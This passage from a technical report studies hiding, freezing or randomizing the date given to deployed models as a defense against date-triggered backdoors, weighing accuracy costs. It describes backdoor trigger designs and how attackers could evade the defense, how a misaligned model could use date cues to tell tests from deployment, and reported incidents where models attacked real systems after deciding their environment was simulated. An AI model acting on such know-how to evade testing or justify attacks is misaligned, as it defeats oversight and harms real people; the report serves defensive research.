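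They should also ask the model for the current year in every condition, in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect the result. If it answers 2026 but makes no malicious call, the backdoor depends on the text rather than on the model's conclusion. If it can't work out the year, the test can't show whether an inferred date would trigger the backdoor. Models as small as SilentCall's may well be unable to work it out, so someone should also train the backdoor into a larger one. A trigger year well after the larger model's training cutoff would avoid confusion with the year it assumes by default.

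A thousand requests would be enough to find a large effect. If none of them produced a malicious call, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. Rates up to about 1% would be hard to interpret, because the poisoned models sometimes make the call without the trigger.

An operator could use the results to decide how much to hide. If only the written year matters, software could shift or remove every year in all of an agent's input and in its own notes. If an implied year is enough, no filter of that kind will work. Hiding the date would then protect only instances whose tasks contain few clues, such as a model that translates single sentences without tools or memory.

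## What is lost when the date is missing, vague or wrong

A model that translates single sentences hardly ever needs the date, so hiding it loses very little, but a model that manages someone's calendar needs it for most requests. The date also slightly affects a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time, so removing or altering it can turn a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

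### How precise the date has to be

For many tasks the month or the year is enough. For others, ordinary software could do the part that depends on the date and give the model only the result.

| Task | Least precise date that is enough | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a meeting for tomorrow | Day | A calendar program that accepts "tomorrow" |
| Checking whether a 30-day return period is over | Day | A function that returns the days left |
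| Working out a person's age | Month, except in the month of the birthday | A function that returns the age |
| Searching for recent information | Year, or month for fast-moving subjects | A search engine that sorts by date |
| Judging whether learned facts may be out of date | Year | The training cutoff, with an instruction to check for later changes |
| Deciding whether to repeat an earlier lookup | None | The time since the lookup |
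| Translating, summarizing or sorting text by topic | None | Nothing |

These replacements work because software outside the model can still read the true date. When a user asks for a meeting "tomorrow at 3", the model can pass those words to the calendar program, which works out the day. The program has to reply "booked for tomorrow", since a reply with the full date would put that date into the model's input. The operator can also keep giving the model the weekday and the time of day, which repeat every week and can't by themselves activate a trigger tied to a particular year. However, a developer has to write a function for each kind of date question, and users will ask questions that nobody planned for.

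A vague or wrong date can make a model miscalculate people's ages. A model given only the year can't calculate whether someone's birthday has passed, so any age it gives may be off by one year. If it is also given the month, this problem remains only for people whose birthday is in the current month, about one in 12. If the date is shifted randomly by up to a year either way, the model would get about half of all ages wrong by a year, because the average shift is six months and a six-month shift crosses a birthday half the time.

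### Questions about today and tomorrow

Some questions have a new answer every day. For *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 320 of them in Chinese and paired each with a program that finds the right answer on a website at the time of the test. One question asks whether the National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. On October 31, 2025, the right answer was no, but a day later it was a list of three shows, so a model whose date was off by one day would get the question wrong.

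The best models answered only about 46% of the questions correctly, even though the system prompt gave them the current time. Much of this had nothing to do with the date. Problems finding information caused 45% of the errors, most often because the agents relied on search result previews without opening the pages. But some agents did lose track of the date, for instance by looking up an event from 2024 and then continuing as if it were still 2024. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the test without a date, so there is no measurement of how much worse the agents would have done, though they could hardly have answered a question about tomorrow without first finding out what day it was.

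A model usually needs only the year to search for recent information, but if it assumes the wrong year, it may search for the wrong thing. In 2026, a search assistant added "2025" to a query about a company's bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting security flaws, though the company could have changed its rules since 2025. Withholding the date would probably make such errors more common, because the model would assume the year it learned in training. Telling it the year would help, but would also set off a backdoor triggered by that year. A safer fix is to leave the year out of queries and have the search engine put the newest results first.

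The answers to legal questions can depend on the year because laws change. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite Article 74 of China's Criminal Law, under which the same facts lead to opposite conclusions about probation in the 2009 and 2023 versions. When they asked models to recite articles as they stood in different years, the models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and worse on older and newer ones. Search agents could have looked up the right version, but they rarely restricted their queries to a time period.

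Withholding today's date should do little harm when a model is asked about a crime committed in 2010, because the case includes the relevant year. Answering a question about current law requires at least the current year, and the exact day if the law changes partway through that year. Fan and colleagues built a database that records when each version of an article of law was in force and returns only the versions that fit the date of the case. For questions about current law, an operator could give such a database the true date without showing it to the model.

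### Knowledge that has gone out of date

A model needs some sense of the date to recognize that its knowledge may be old. *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* discusses a cutoff sentence that OpenAI added for gpt-4o mini, which helped with this problem without giving the current date. An operator could withhold the date, keep the fixed cutoff line, and tell the model to check anything that may have changed since the cutoff.

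*ViAdminShift* provides the best measurements of what the current date adds. Vietnam's reform merged wards and cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, so many old addresses now belong to a province with a different name. Of the 67 models tested, 20 clearly knew about the reform, because they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question contained neither a date nor a mention of the reform, 14 of those 20 rarely used that knowledge, giving the new province alone for at most 11% of the old addresses.

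Six of the 20 models answered every question correctly when the question included a month and year, so they didn't need the day. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, adding the word "currently" worked about as well as adding the month and year on questions that left out the old province's name. An operator could add that word to users' questions automatically without revealing anything about the date.

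This defense usually targets the date line in the system prompt. With reasoning switched off, that line did little for most models, so they would lose little without it. With reasoning on, it helped some models more than others. GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave only the old province for 70% to 78% of addresses, while Fable 5.1 gave the new one first 90% of the time.

Meta's Muse-Glimmer would lose much more. With its usual template, which supplies the current date, it gave only the new province for 55% of the old addresses. That share fell to 9% without the lines giving its cutoff and the date.

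For facts that have changed, a frozen date can be worse than no date. Muse-Glimmer gave only the old province for 89% of the addresses when it had no date, and for 99% when it had a date from before the reform. The false January 2025 date mentioned earlier made a far larger difference for Claude Opus 5.5. An operator can avoid most of this loss by choosing a date after the training cutoff, because everything the model learned in training had happened by then.

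Giving a model the true date can also lower its accuracy. When the question gave the current month and year, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 lost 18 to 21 percentage points of accuracy on wards that had stayed in the same province, because they wrongly placed those wards in a neighboring province.

For tasks like those in *ViAdminShift*, replacing the date line with a tool that the model can call when it needs the date is not much better than giving no date. Five of six models tested there without reasoning never called the tool unless instructed to. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

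### Deciding whether to look something up again

Sometimes a model needs to know how much time has passed rather than what the date is. If a user asks for a share price in the morning and again in the afternoon, the model should look it up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on such decisions. They created conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to archives, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People then judged whether the model should repeat the lookup or use the answer it already had.

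The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people largely agreed and scored each model as

score = ½ × (share of necessary lookups it made + share of unnecessary lookups it avoided)

A model scores 50% if it always looks things up or never does. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often, including when they didn't need to.

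Cheng and colleagues also tried giving the length of the gap instead of the timestamps, which made little difference. For this task, then, an operator could replace dates with phrases such as "three hours later", which don't reveal the year, and probably lose nothing. But the researchers greatly improved several small models by training them on some of these cases, so future models might make much better use of the time. Removing it without giving the gap instead could then hurt their performance more.

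### Questions that have nothing to do with the date

Zahran and colleagues measured how much the date affects models on tasks where it should be irrelevant. They gave six models 96 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions about academic subjects), GSM8K (grade-school math), IFEval (instructions about format and wording) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They varied only the date, comparing nine dates from 2024 through 2026.

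Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. The changes in each direction mostly canceled out, so accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 points. Even moving the date forward by a single day switched a median of 4.3%. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Right/wrong switches, two dates in 2024–2026 | Right/wrong switches, consecutive days | Answers with different text, two dates in 2024–2026 |
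|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 38% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 81% |

In one case, Mistral's model was asked whether a standard test proves that a certain polynomial can't be factored. It applied the test correctly when the prompt gave the date as February 10, 2025, but when the date was November 25, 2025, it added a requirement that the test doesn't have and got the answer wrong.

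Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with dates from throughout 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7.8 on math and 4.8 on programming, and reached as high as 6, 14 and 7. These gaps are larger than the 2.3 points that Zahran and colleagues found because they are between the best and worst dates of a whole year rather than between two typical dates.

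No date was consistently better across models. On the multiple-choice questions, two models' scores were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. An operator therefore can't pick one good date for every model, but replacing the true date with another recent one shouldn't reduce accuracy on average.

The date mostly affects questions the model is already unsure about. Llama 3.1 8B gave its answer an average probability of 84% on MMLU questions where it chose the same answer all year, compared with 42% on questions where its choice changed with the date. The effect grew when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because a different word early on can lead to different steps later.

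Other small changes affect a model's answers about as much as changing the date does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied by the same amount across six wordings of a short system prompt as across a year of dates. Zahran and colleagues found that processing questions in batches of 8 instead of 32 changed about as many answers as moving the date by one day. Operators make changes like these all the time without worrying about them, so sensitivity to the date is a weak reason to reject the defense on tasks that don't involve the date.

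### Dates far from the present

A wrong date can cause much larger losses. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings, from the year 0 to 9999, for disruptive dates. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 points on MMLU when its prompt gave the date as January 17, 3846. Llama 3.2 3B lost 20.8 points on IFEval with a date in September 1963 and 18.8 on MMLU with one in February 1941. The other four models had no statistically significant losses.

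The Llama models mostly refused to answer. At the date in 3846, 33 of the 36 answers that had changed from right to wrong contained a refusal. Some responses gave the reason that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023 and the current year was 3846. The fixed cutoff line in Meta's template contributes to this. When the researchers changed that line in Llama 3.2 3B's prompt to give a cutoff in 1900, the drop in its MMLU score at the 1941 date disappeared. The exact day also matters. When the date was July 14, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on MMLU or math in any year they tried.

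An operator is unlikely to set such a date except by accident, and the most likely accidental dates seem less harmful. The dates that a broken clock often gives, January 1 of 1970 or 2000, changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points in either direction. None of the dates tested from 2024 through 2026 caused a statistically significant loss compared with the researchers' baseline date in mid-2026. The largest loss among them was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval, where the model more often failed to finish its answer. Shifting the date by a year or two should therefore be fairly safe for these models, but shifting it by several decades could make some of them refuse ordinary requests.

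### Jailbreaks, refusals and harm detectors

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B when the prompt gave the date as April 26, 2026. When they reran the jailbreaks with that date, all 786 worked again and produced identical text. With other dates from 2024 through 2026, 15% to 32% failed.

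Randomizing the date probably doesn't add protection against jailbreaks. The researchers tested only jailbreaks that had already worked on one date, so they could find some that stopped working on other dates but none that started working. An attacker could also retry in new sessions, each with a new date, and would usually succeed within a few attempts, since only 2.5% of the jailbreaks failed on all eight randomly chosen dates. With a frozen date, an attacker could perfect a jailbreak on one instance and expect it to work on the others until the date changes.

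Plausible dates had little effect on whether models wrongly refused harmless requests. The researchers gave each model 100 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and no date from 2024 through 2026 changed any model's refusal rate by a statistically significant amount, but dates in the distant past did. A date in February 1941 raised refusals from 6% to 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 12% to 24% for Mistral's model.

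The date also affected detectors that read Llama 3.2 3B's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. The researchers trained two types with the date April 26, 2026, and set each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. With dates in mid-December 2024 or mid-January, one type missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts instead of 2.4%, and the other missed 2.7% to 3.1% instead of 1.5%. A date in September 1963 had the opposite effect, and the detectors flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts. (These figures are averages over the deeper half of the model's layers.)

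An operator who changes the date should therefore retest any such detector. One round of testing is enough if the date is frozen. If dates are random, the operator has to test across the whole range, and a threshold that works well on average may miss more harmful prompts in instances given the least favorable dates.

### Random dates across a fleet

If every instance has the true date, the date's effect on answers changes from day to day but is the same for every instance on a given day. With random dates, two colleagues who ask the same question at the same moment could get different answers, one right and one wrong. For four of the six models that Zahran and colleagues tested, changing from one plausible date to another switched about as many answers as moving to the next day, so these differences would be no larger than those users already encounter from one day to the next. For the two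 Llama models, they would be about twice as large.

Giving instances different dates would make faults harder to investigate. An engineer who enters a customer's request with a different date might not see the bad answer the customer reported. The company would need to record each instance's stated date and use it when trying to reproduce the problem. If the offset changes every session, even the customer may not be able to reproduce it.

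Because so many answers differ in wording when the date changes, a comparison of two instances given different dates has to focus on their tool calls. Nobody has measured how often a model without a backdoor makes different tool calls when given different dates.

Random dates have one small advantage for accuracy, which is that the good and bad effects of individual dates largely average out across the fleet. A single shared date could make every instance slightly less accurate at once. To estimate the fleet's average accuracy, a tester should sample the dates that customers' instances will receive, because a score from one date could be a few points too high or too low.

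### Repeatable results from a frozen date

A frozen date removes this source of variation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice on each of seven days in December 2025. The two scores for each day were identical, but scores on one benchmark varied by up to 4 percentage points over the week. Apparently, only the date that OpenAI adds had changed. With a fixed date, the company could have compared results from different days directly.

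Freezing the date makes results exactly repeatable only if everything else stays the same too. Otherwise, it makes them somewhat more consistent. In a small trial by Zahran and colleagues, upgrading one software library changed 10 of 32 responses even though the date was fixed. Answers can also change because a busy online service processes varying numbers of requests together.

### A personal assistant, a coding agent and a batch classifier

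The loss is greatest for personal assistants. Their users ask about tomorrow's appointments, next week's bills and how long their passports are valid, and a date that is wrong by even one day can lead to a missed meeting or a late payment, as the developer in Bogotá found. Withholding the date is safer than giving a false one, because the assistant can at least detect that the date is missing. But it may then prompt the user for the date, and most users will type it in. The backdoor can then fire in every conversation where a user does so during the trigger year.

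To avoid this, the developer would have to build calendar functions that accept relative dates, or shift every date the assistant reads and shift it back whenever the assistant acts. Either would be a large project for a product that handles emails, receipts and photos. Giving only the month wouldn't solve the problem, because most of these requests depend on the day.

A coding agent needs the date less often. Most programming tasks don't involve it, and software can handle many of the exceptions. Version control programs record the date of each change themselves, and a package manager can install the latest version of a library without the model supplying a date. If the agent needs the last hour's errors, it can request "the last hour" from the log program. Removing the date line therefore does little harm, although the agent may mishandle things such as expiring security certificates, or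 use an outdated version of a library because it underestimates how much time has passed.

Removing the other dates that a coding agent reads would do far more harm. Programmers use timestamps to work out what happened before a failure, so an agent that can't see them will be worse at finding bugs. A false date in the prompt can also conflict with true dates in the files. An agent that believes it is 2026 might decide that a correct timestamp from 2028 is the bug and change it. Shifting all the timestamps would avoid this, but the operator would have to shift the computer's clock as well.

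A batch classifier labels many documents, for example by sorting a company's customer complaints by topic. It uses no tools and holds no conversation, and the topic of a complaint doesn't depend on today's date, so withholding or freezing the date does almost no harm. Freezing it can also make the labels more consistent. If the classifier's labels changed as often as Mistral's benchmark answers did, at 2.7%, two runs over the same 100,000 complaints on consecutive days would disagree on at least 2,700 of them. A frozen date would remove that disagreement, while random dates would introduce it within a single run, so two identical complaints could get different labels.

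The exceptions are labels that depend on the date, such as "overdue" or "customer under 18". Ordinary code can assign those, since the due date or date of birth is usually already in a database.

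## What happens when a model notices that its date is false

A batch classifier will probably never notice that its date is wrong, but an agent that reads emails and log files may well notice, and could then draw wrong conclusions about the rest of its situation.

Freezing or randomizing the date usually gives the model a false date, unless the prompt explains that the date is frozen or random. Withholding the date gives it no date at all, and coarsening gives it a true one, provided that the prompt says "July 2027" and doesn't present July 1 as today's date. In either of these cases, the model may still assume the wrong year.

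### How models come to doubt a date

In September 2025, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in a simulated business, complained about the date line that OpenAI had begun adding. Andon Labs had told gpt-5-mini that it was August 10, 2026, a future date chosen so that later models could take the same test, but OpenAI's line gave the true date, September 17, 2025. In its reasoning, the model noted the conflict and planned to ask whether it should "simulate" starting from the later date. It then began to question other details, remarking, for example, that the simulation seemed simplified because suppliers would accept bank details by email and deliver the goods.

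Andon Labs speculated that OpenAI had added the date to fix some safety risk, but had no evidence of this. The model was right that it was in a simulation, and the published excerpts don't show it behaving any worse because it believed this. But they show that a conflict between two dates can lead a model to doubt much more than the date.

A model that doubts the date doesn't always doubt everything else it is shown. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, describes an agent that treated its environment as simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call, but never treated the people or the data as invented.

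Models can also mistake a true date for a false one. Gemini 3's system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model treated it as an imagined future and judged a user's writing to be fiction, according to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious case. The company had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and told it, wrongly, that it had no internet access. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model had recognized in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

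The same model attacked a real software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the maintainer was real and listed the bad arguments in their answers. The models cited the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation in 12% of answers, although Mythos 5 had been in use only since June 2026. In 90% of answers, they cited the instruction file for Claude in the maintainer's project, but many human programmers have such a file. In about 1%, they argued that several sources agreeing on the date was a sign of a very thorough simulation.

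These mistakes fit the earlier finding that models keep traces of the year they learned in training. Such a model might at first be less likely to treat a date frozen near its release as false than the true date. But if it later found a file dated two years after the frozen date, it would have evidence that the date was false.

### Does the doubt change what the model does?

Anthropic's first report blamed the PyPI attack on the model's false belief that it was in a simulation, but by September 2026 Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers edited what the model had most recently read, then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, with or without that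 evidence.

The model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when it was told outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. Anthropic now attributes the attack partly to biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. If that is right, the year was more an excuse than a cause, and changing it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. Similarly, when Järviniemi and colleagues added to the model's notes up to 16 corrections indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, the model continued the attack in every trial.

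Other models' behavior seems to depend more on whether they conclude that their situation is real. An unreleased Anthropic model had broken into outside systems, then stopped when it recognized a real company. Researchers replayed that moment and wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves. The model always stopped if that text said the situation was real, and never did if it said the internet was simulated. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after stating that their environment was fake. They were correct, so it isn't clear what they would do in a real environment.

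The effect also depends on what kind of test the model suspects. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely, whereas one that suspects a test of its values generally holds back, as Järviniemi and colleagues observed. On ordinary questions, suspecting a test may make little difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers. A false date is therefore most dangerous in agents that can do real damage and become careless when they think their environment is simulated.

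### Would false dates teach models to distrust their instructions?

Giving deployed models false dates could lead them to distrust what operators tell them, or to treat real work as a test. During a long task, an agent that notices its date is false might also doubt other statements from its operator, such as a warning that a server holds real customer data. Deployment alone can't make this distrust last, because it doesn't change the model's weights. But later models could learn it if developers train them on conversations in which an earlier model doubted its date.

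Research by Google DeepMind makes this second route plausible. The researchers measured how often Gemini disbelieved the date when asked to summarize documents from 2026, then looked for the source of the habit. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that hadn't yet been fine-tuned and trained it on responses to 10,000 prompts. The resulting model also disbelieved dates when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when they came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without the habit.

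Gemini's responses to the roughly 5% to 10% of prompts that mentioned dates were enough to pass the habit on. Replacing just those responses with Olmo's removed the habit, but dropping the prompts that mentioned dates had almost no effect. The researchers aren't sure why, but they suggest one possibility is that the model generalizes from milder versions of the behavior in the remaining responses. A developer who trains on conversations from a service with false dates may therefore be unable to remove the resulting suspicion by deleting the conversations that show it, and may have to supply better responses about dates instead.

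The objection holds only if models notice the false dates often enough to matter and their suspicion affects real work. Some models already mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a 2026 addendum to an OpenAI system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), which gives a rate of 0.76% in the company's internal use. Nobody has measured whether false dates would raise that rate.

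There is also a reply to the objection, which is that if real use contains plenty of odd dates, an odd date stops being a sign of a test. By Bayes' rule,

P(test | odd date) = P(odd date | test) × P(test) / P(odd date)

Suppose 1% of a model's tasks are tests. If the date looks wrong in half of the tests but in only 1% of real tasks, 34% of the tasks with wrong-looking dates are tests. If the date also looks wrong in half of the real tasks, that share falls to 1%, the same as among all tasks, so a wrong-looking date doesn't help the model identify tests.

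Odd dates stop being a sign of testing only if they are about as common in real use as in tests. If operators randomize the date for customers while evaluators use the true one, an odd date becomes a sign of real use, and a model that behaves well only in tests can use it to tell when to stop behaving well. The model also needs information that odd dates are common in real use, or it will keep treating them as signs of a test.

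Even then, the date is only one clue to whether a model is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained to tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six models. In the best layer of each model, the classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What a designer gains from an AI's uncertainty

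An AI that can't tell tests from real use is easier to test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyzes this as a game. A designer has an AI that may be aligned or misaligned, and must decide whether to deploy it on a task with one good action and one bad one. An aligned AI prefers the good action. A misaligned AI gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, but only if the task is real. It gets 0 if the designer doesn't deploy it.

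If the misaligned AI knows when it is in a test, it passes every test and misbehaves once deployed, so testing is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the AI takes *N* tests that look exactly like the real task and remembers none of them, which a designer could arrange by running fresh copies. The AI knows the rules of the game but not which stage it has reached, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability *p* every time. If the designer deploys it only after *N* good actions in a row, its expected payoff is

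p^N × [R − (R + 1)p]

The first part is the chance of passing every test, and the part in brackets is what it expects to gain from the real task. It does best by choosing

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

If *R* is 1 and there are ten tests, the misaligned AI chooses the good action about 45% of the time and has a 1-in-2,700 chance of passing them all. If *R* is 9, it chooses the good action 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing all ten. Adding tests always lowers its chance of passing them all, which falls to about 1 in 100,000 with 100 tests when *R* is 9.

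An AI that passes the tests will still choose the good action on the real task with probability *p*, because it can't tell that the task is real. Deploying an AI known to be misaligned can even be worthwhile if the designer values good work enough. By committing in advance to accept a certain share of bad actions in the tests, the designer can get the AI to behave well nearly *R*/(*R* + 1) of the time, or 90% when *R* is 9.

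The AI can also receive clues about its situation without ruining the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose a misaligned AI if every clue has some fixed minimum chance of appearing in each test. They don't discuss dates, but a date is such a clue. If the tests never contain the year 2030, an AI that reads "2030" can conclude that it is deployed, and the proof no longer applies. The designer can fix this by using 2030 in some of the tests, without giving deployed instances a false date. Withholding the date in both tests and deployment would remove the clue.

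The result applies to an AI that weighs its payoffs, which a simple planted backdoor doesn't do. Mythos 5 didn't behave like the AI in the model either, because it treated a possible simulation as permission to attack, not as a test it might fail. The designer also needs realistic tests and has to recognize a bad action in them. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is always possible for work that involves long-term planning.

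### Being honest with the model about its date

Chen and colleagues also mention that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have welfare. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organization Forethought, gives a more practical reason for honesty. An AI company might one day want to offer a model whose goals differ from its own something in exchange for help. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because companies routinely put models in invented situations and control nearly everything the models read. Forethought adds that companies may have moral obligations to the models they create.

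Under the draft policy, a company would reserve a pair of text markers and promise never to intentionally deceive a model with a statement between them. The promise wouldn't cover text used in early training or some models that the company has trained not to trust the markers. Outside the markers, the company could still test models' behavior with false statements, but it couldn't make fake offers of cooperation to a model that didn't know about the policy. It would also keep the prompts it used to deceive models, so that it could later compensate any model the deception had harmed.

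A false date in an ordinary system prompt wouldn't break these rules. It could cause trouble if the company offered a deal with a deadline, since the model would need the true date to judge the offer. Putting that date between the markers would also expose it to any backdoor, so it would be better for the company to give the deadline as a number of days.

An operator can avoid stating a falsehood by labeling the date. For a frozen date, the prompt could read, "This is a fixed reference date. Today's date may be later." For a random one, it could read, "This date may differ from the true date." The operator shouldn't state the largest possible offset, because a model given the date "March 2031" and a maximum offset of one year can infer that 2030 has arrived.

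Labeling the date probably keeps most of the protection, because a backdoor triggered only by "2030" in the date line still won't activate. Someone could test this by adding the label to SilentCall's requests dated 2024 and counting the malicious calls. An attacker who expected the label could train the backdoor to ignore labeled dates and rely on other evidence of the date, but an attacker could do much the same against an unlabeled false date.

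Openly labeling the date as unreliable might even help against a model with harmful aims of its own, since a date that is known to vary is a poor signal for coordinated action. The label also gives an innocent explanation for a file that seems to come from the future, so the model has less reason to suspect a test.

The main disadvantage of labeling the date as unreliable is that the model may look for the true one by asking the user or checking a clock. The operator could instruct it to leave dates to the calendar tool, but instructions can become less effective during a long task. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped its attack immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An operator may therefore need to repeat the label. Evaluators should also include it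 in their tests, because if it appeared only in real use, a model could infer from it that it isn't in a test.

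## How attackers could respond, and what other defenses cover

An attacker who expects operators to hide the date can choose another trigger, such as the region, account or topic that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest. The defense's value therefore depends partly on how well these substitutes serve the attacker. An attacker who wants a mass failure needs, above all, a trigger that many instances would meet at the same moment.

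### Which substitutes still work in unison

| Trigger | When an instance meets it | Do instances fire in unison? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date | When the date line reaches the chosen year | Yes |
| News of a public event | When it reads about the event | Roughly, among instances that read news |
| A message sent to many instances | When it processes the message | Roughly, if the message gets through |
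| A change in widely used software | When its operator installs the update | Over days or weeks |
| A region or an account | From the first day of use | No, matching instances are active from release |
| A topic or a common word | When a user brings it up | No |
| Conversation length | When a chat grows long enough | No |

The triggers at the bottom of the table suit an attacker who wants to steal from particular users or cause scattered damage. They also start firing soon after release, while people are still deciding whether to trust the model. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* adds a waiting period before the backdoor fires, but each instance starts counting when the trigger word appears in its input, so instances still fire at different times.

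News is the closest substitute for the date as a trigger. The attacker doesn't have to deliver it, and a major story reaches many agents within hours. But it misses every agent that doesn't read news, such as one that sorts invoices on a closed network. The attacker also has to pick the event before the model's release. A scheduled event may be canceled, and an unscheduled one may happen at a bad time for the attacker or not at all.

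Triggering the backdoor with a message gives the attacker more control over timing than a date does, but somebody has to send the message through a channel into each company, such as email or a shared document. Filters can block the message, and it leaves evidence that investigators can trace. Matsuoka points out that a trigger phrase is a weakness shared by every copy of the model, so anyone who discovers or buys the phrase can use it.

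Hiding the date removes a trigger that takes no effort or detectable message to deliver, is precise to the day, and reaches instances with no outside connection. Attackers who want many instances to act at the same time then have to accept a less reliable signal or take the risk of sending one. Hiding the date barely hinders attackers who don't need that coordination.

Attackers have to choose a trigger before they know what operators will do. As long as nearly every deployment supplies the true date, the date remains the obvious choice, and the few operators who hide it get the full benefit. If hiding the date became standard, attackers would have more reason to choose a different trigger.

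### Testing under many dates before release

A tester can give the model future dates before any customer uses it, instead of hiding the date from customers' instances. Suppose a model comes out in December 2026 and the tester has 1,000 realistic tasks for it. Running every task once with a date from each year from 2026 through 2045 takes 20,000 runs. A service that handles a million requests a day handles that many in about half an hour.

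The tester should compare tool calls, because test scores would probably miss the backdoor. SilentCall's models did the requested work correctly while stealing credentials, and the date also changes the scores of ordinary models. Measuring how far each date shifts the output is unreliable too, because the shift can be large without a backdoor. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates moved the output of an ordinary Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as its median date did.

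If each task involves one legitimate tool call, the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend would raise about 17 false alarms for each year. A backdoor that fires on nearly every request in 2030 would add about 1,000 alarms in that year. One that fires on 1% of requests would add ten, and a person reading the flagged calls might notice that all ten send data to the same place.

Threshold triggers take even fewer tasks to find. Any threshold up to the start of 2045 is already active in 2045, so a few tasks dated 2045 would reveal a reliable backdoor. Triggers for a single day are harder to find. If the tester spreads each year's 1,000 tasks evenly over its days, every date comes up at least twice without adding any tasks. But the backdoor would then produce only two or three malicious calls, so someone would have to read all of the roughly 350 flagged calls instead of looking for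 a year with an unusual total.

Anyone can run this test on an open model, but when a closed model's provider adds the true date, only the provider can run it cleanly. The provider also has to repeat the test whenever it updates the weights.

Testing dates alone misses a backdoor that also requires another condition. *MetaBackdoor* demonstrates that a backdoor can require both a particular piece of text and a certain input length. Matsuoka describes another experiment in which backdoors that needed two or three particular words together fired more than 96% of the time when the words were present and less than 0.3% of the time otherwise.

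If a backdoor requires other conditions as well as a date, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Testing 20 years with 10,000 customer names means 200,000 combinations, or two million runs at ten tasks each. Adding 100 possible regions raises that to 200 million runs. The tester would also have to guess which kinds of condition to try. Hiding the date has an advantage over testing because it can work without identifying the other conditions. If the backdoor needs both the year 2030 and a certain customer, removing the year disables it, even if nobody learns which customer it was.

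Testing a model with a future date can also fail if the model recognizes the test. A task dated 2040 looks artificial if it contains nothing newer than 2026. A backdoor that responds only to the stated date would still activate, but an attacker could train one to wait for signs of real use, and a model with harmful aims of its own might notice the mismatch. Testers can change the file dates and the computer's clock to match the stated date, but they can't supply real news from 2040.

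Despite these gaps, testing provides most of the early warning that random dates are supposed to provide. In the earlier example of random offsets, the backdoor fired in about 1,000 customers' instances before anyone noticed a case. Testers can instead give an isolated instance a 2030 date before release and inspect its tool calls, with nothing real at risk. Random dates add exposure to real conditions that a test may lack, such as an actual customer's name, but that is a small benefit for a method that uses customers as test subjects.

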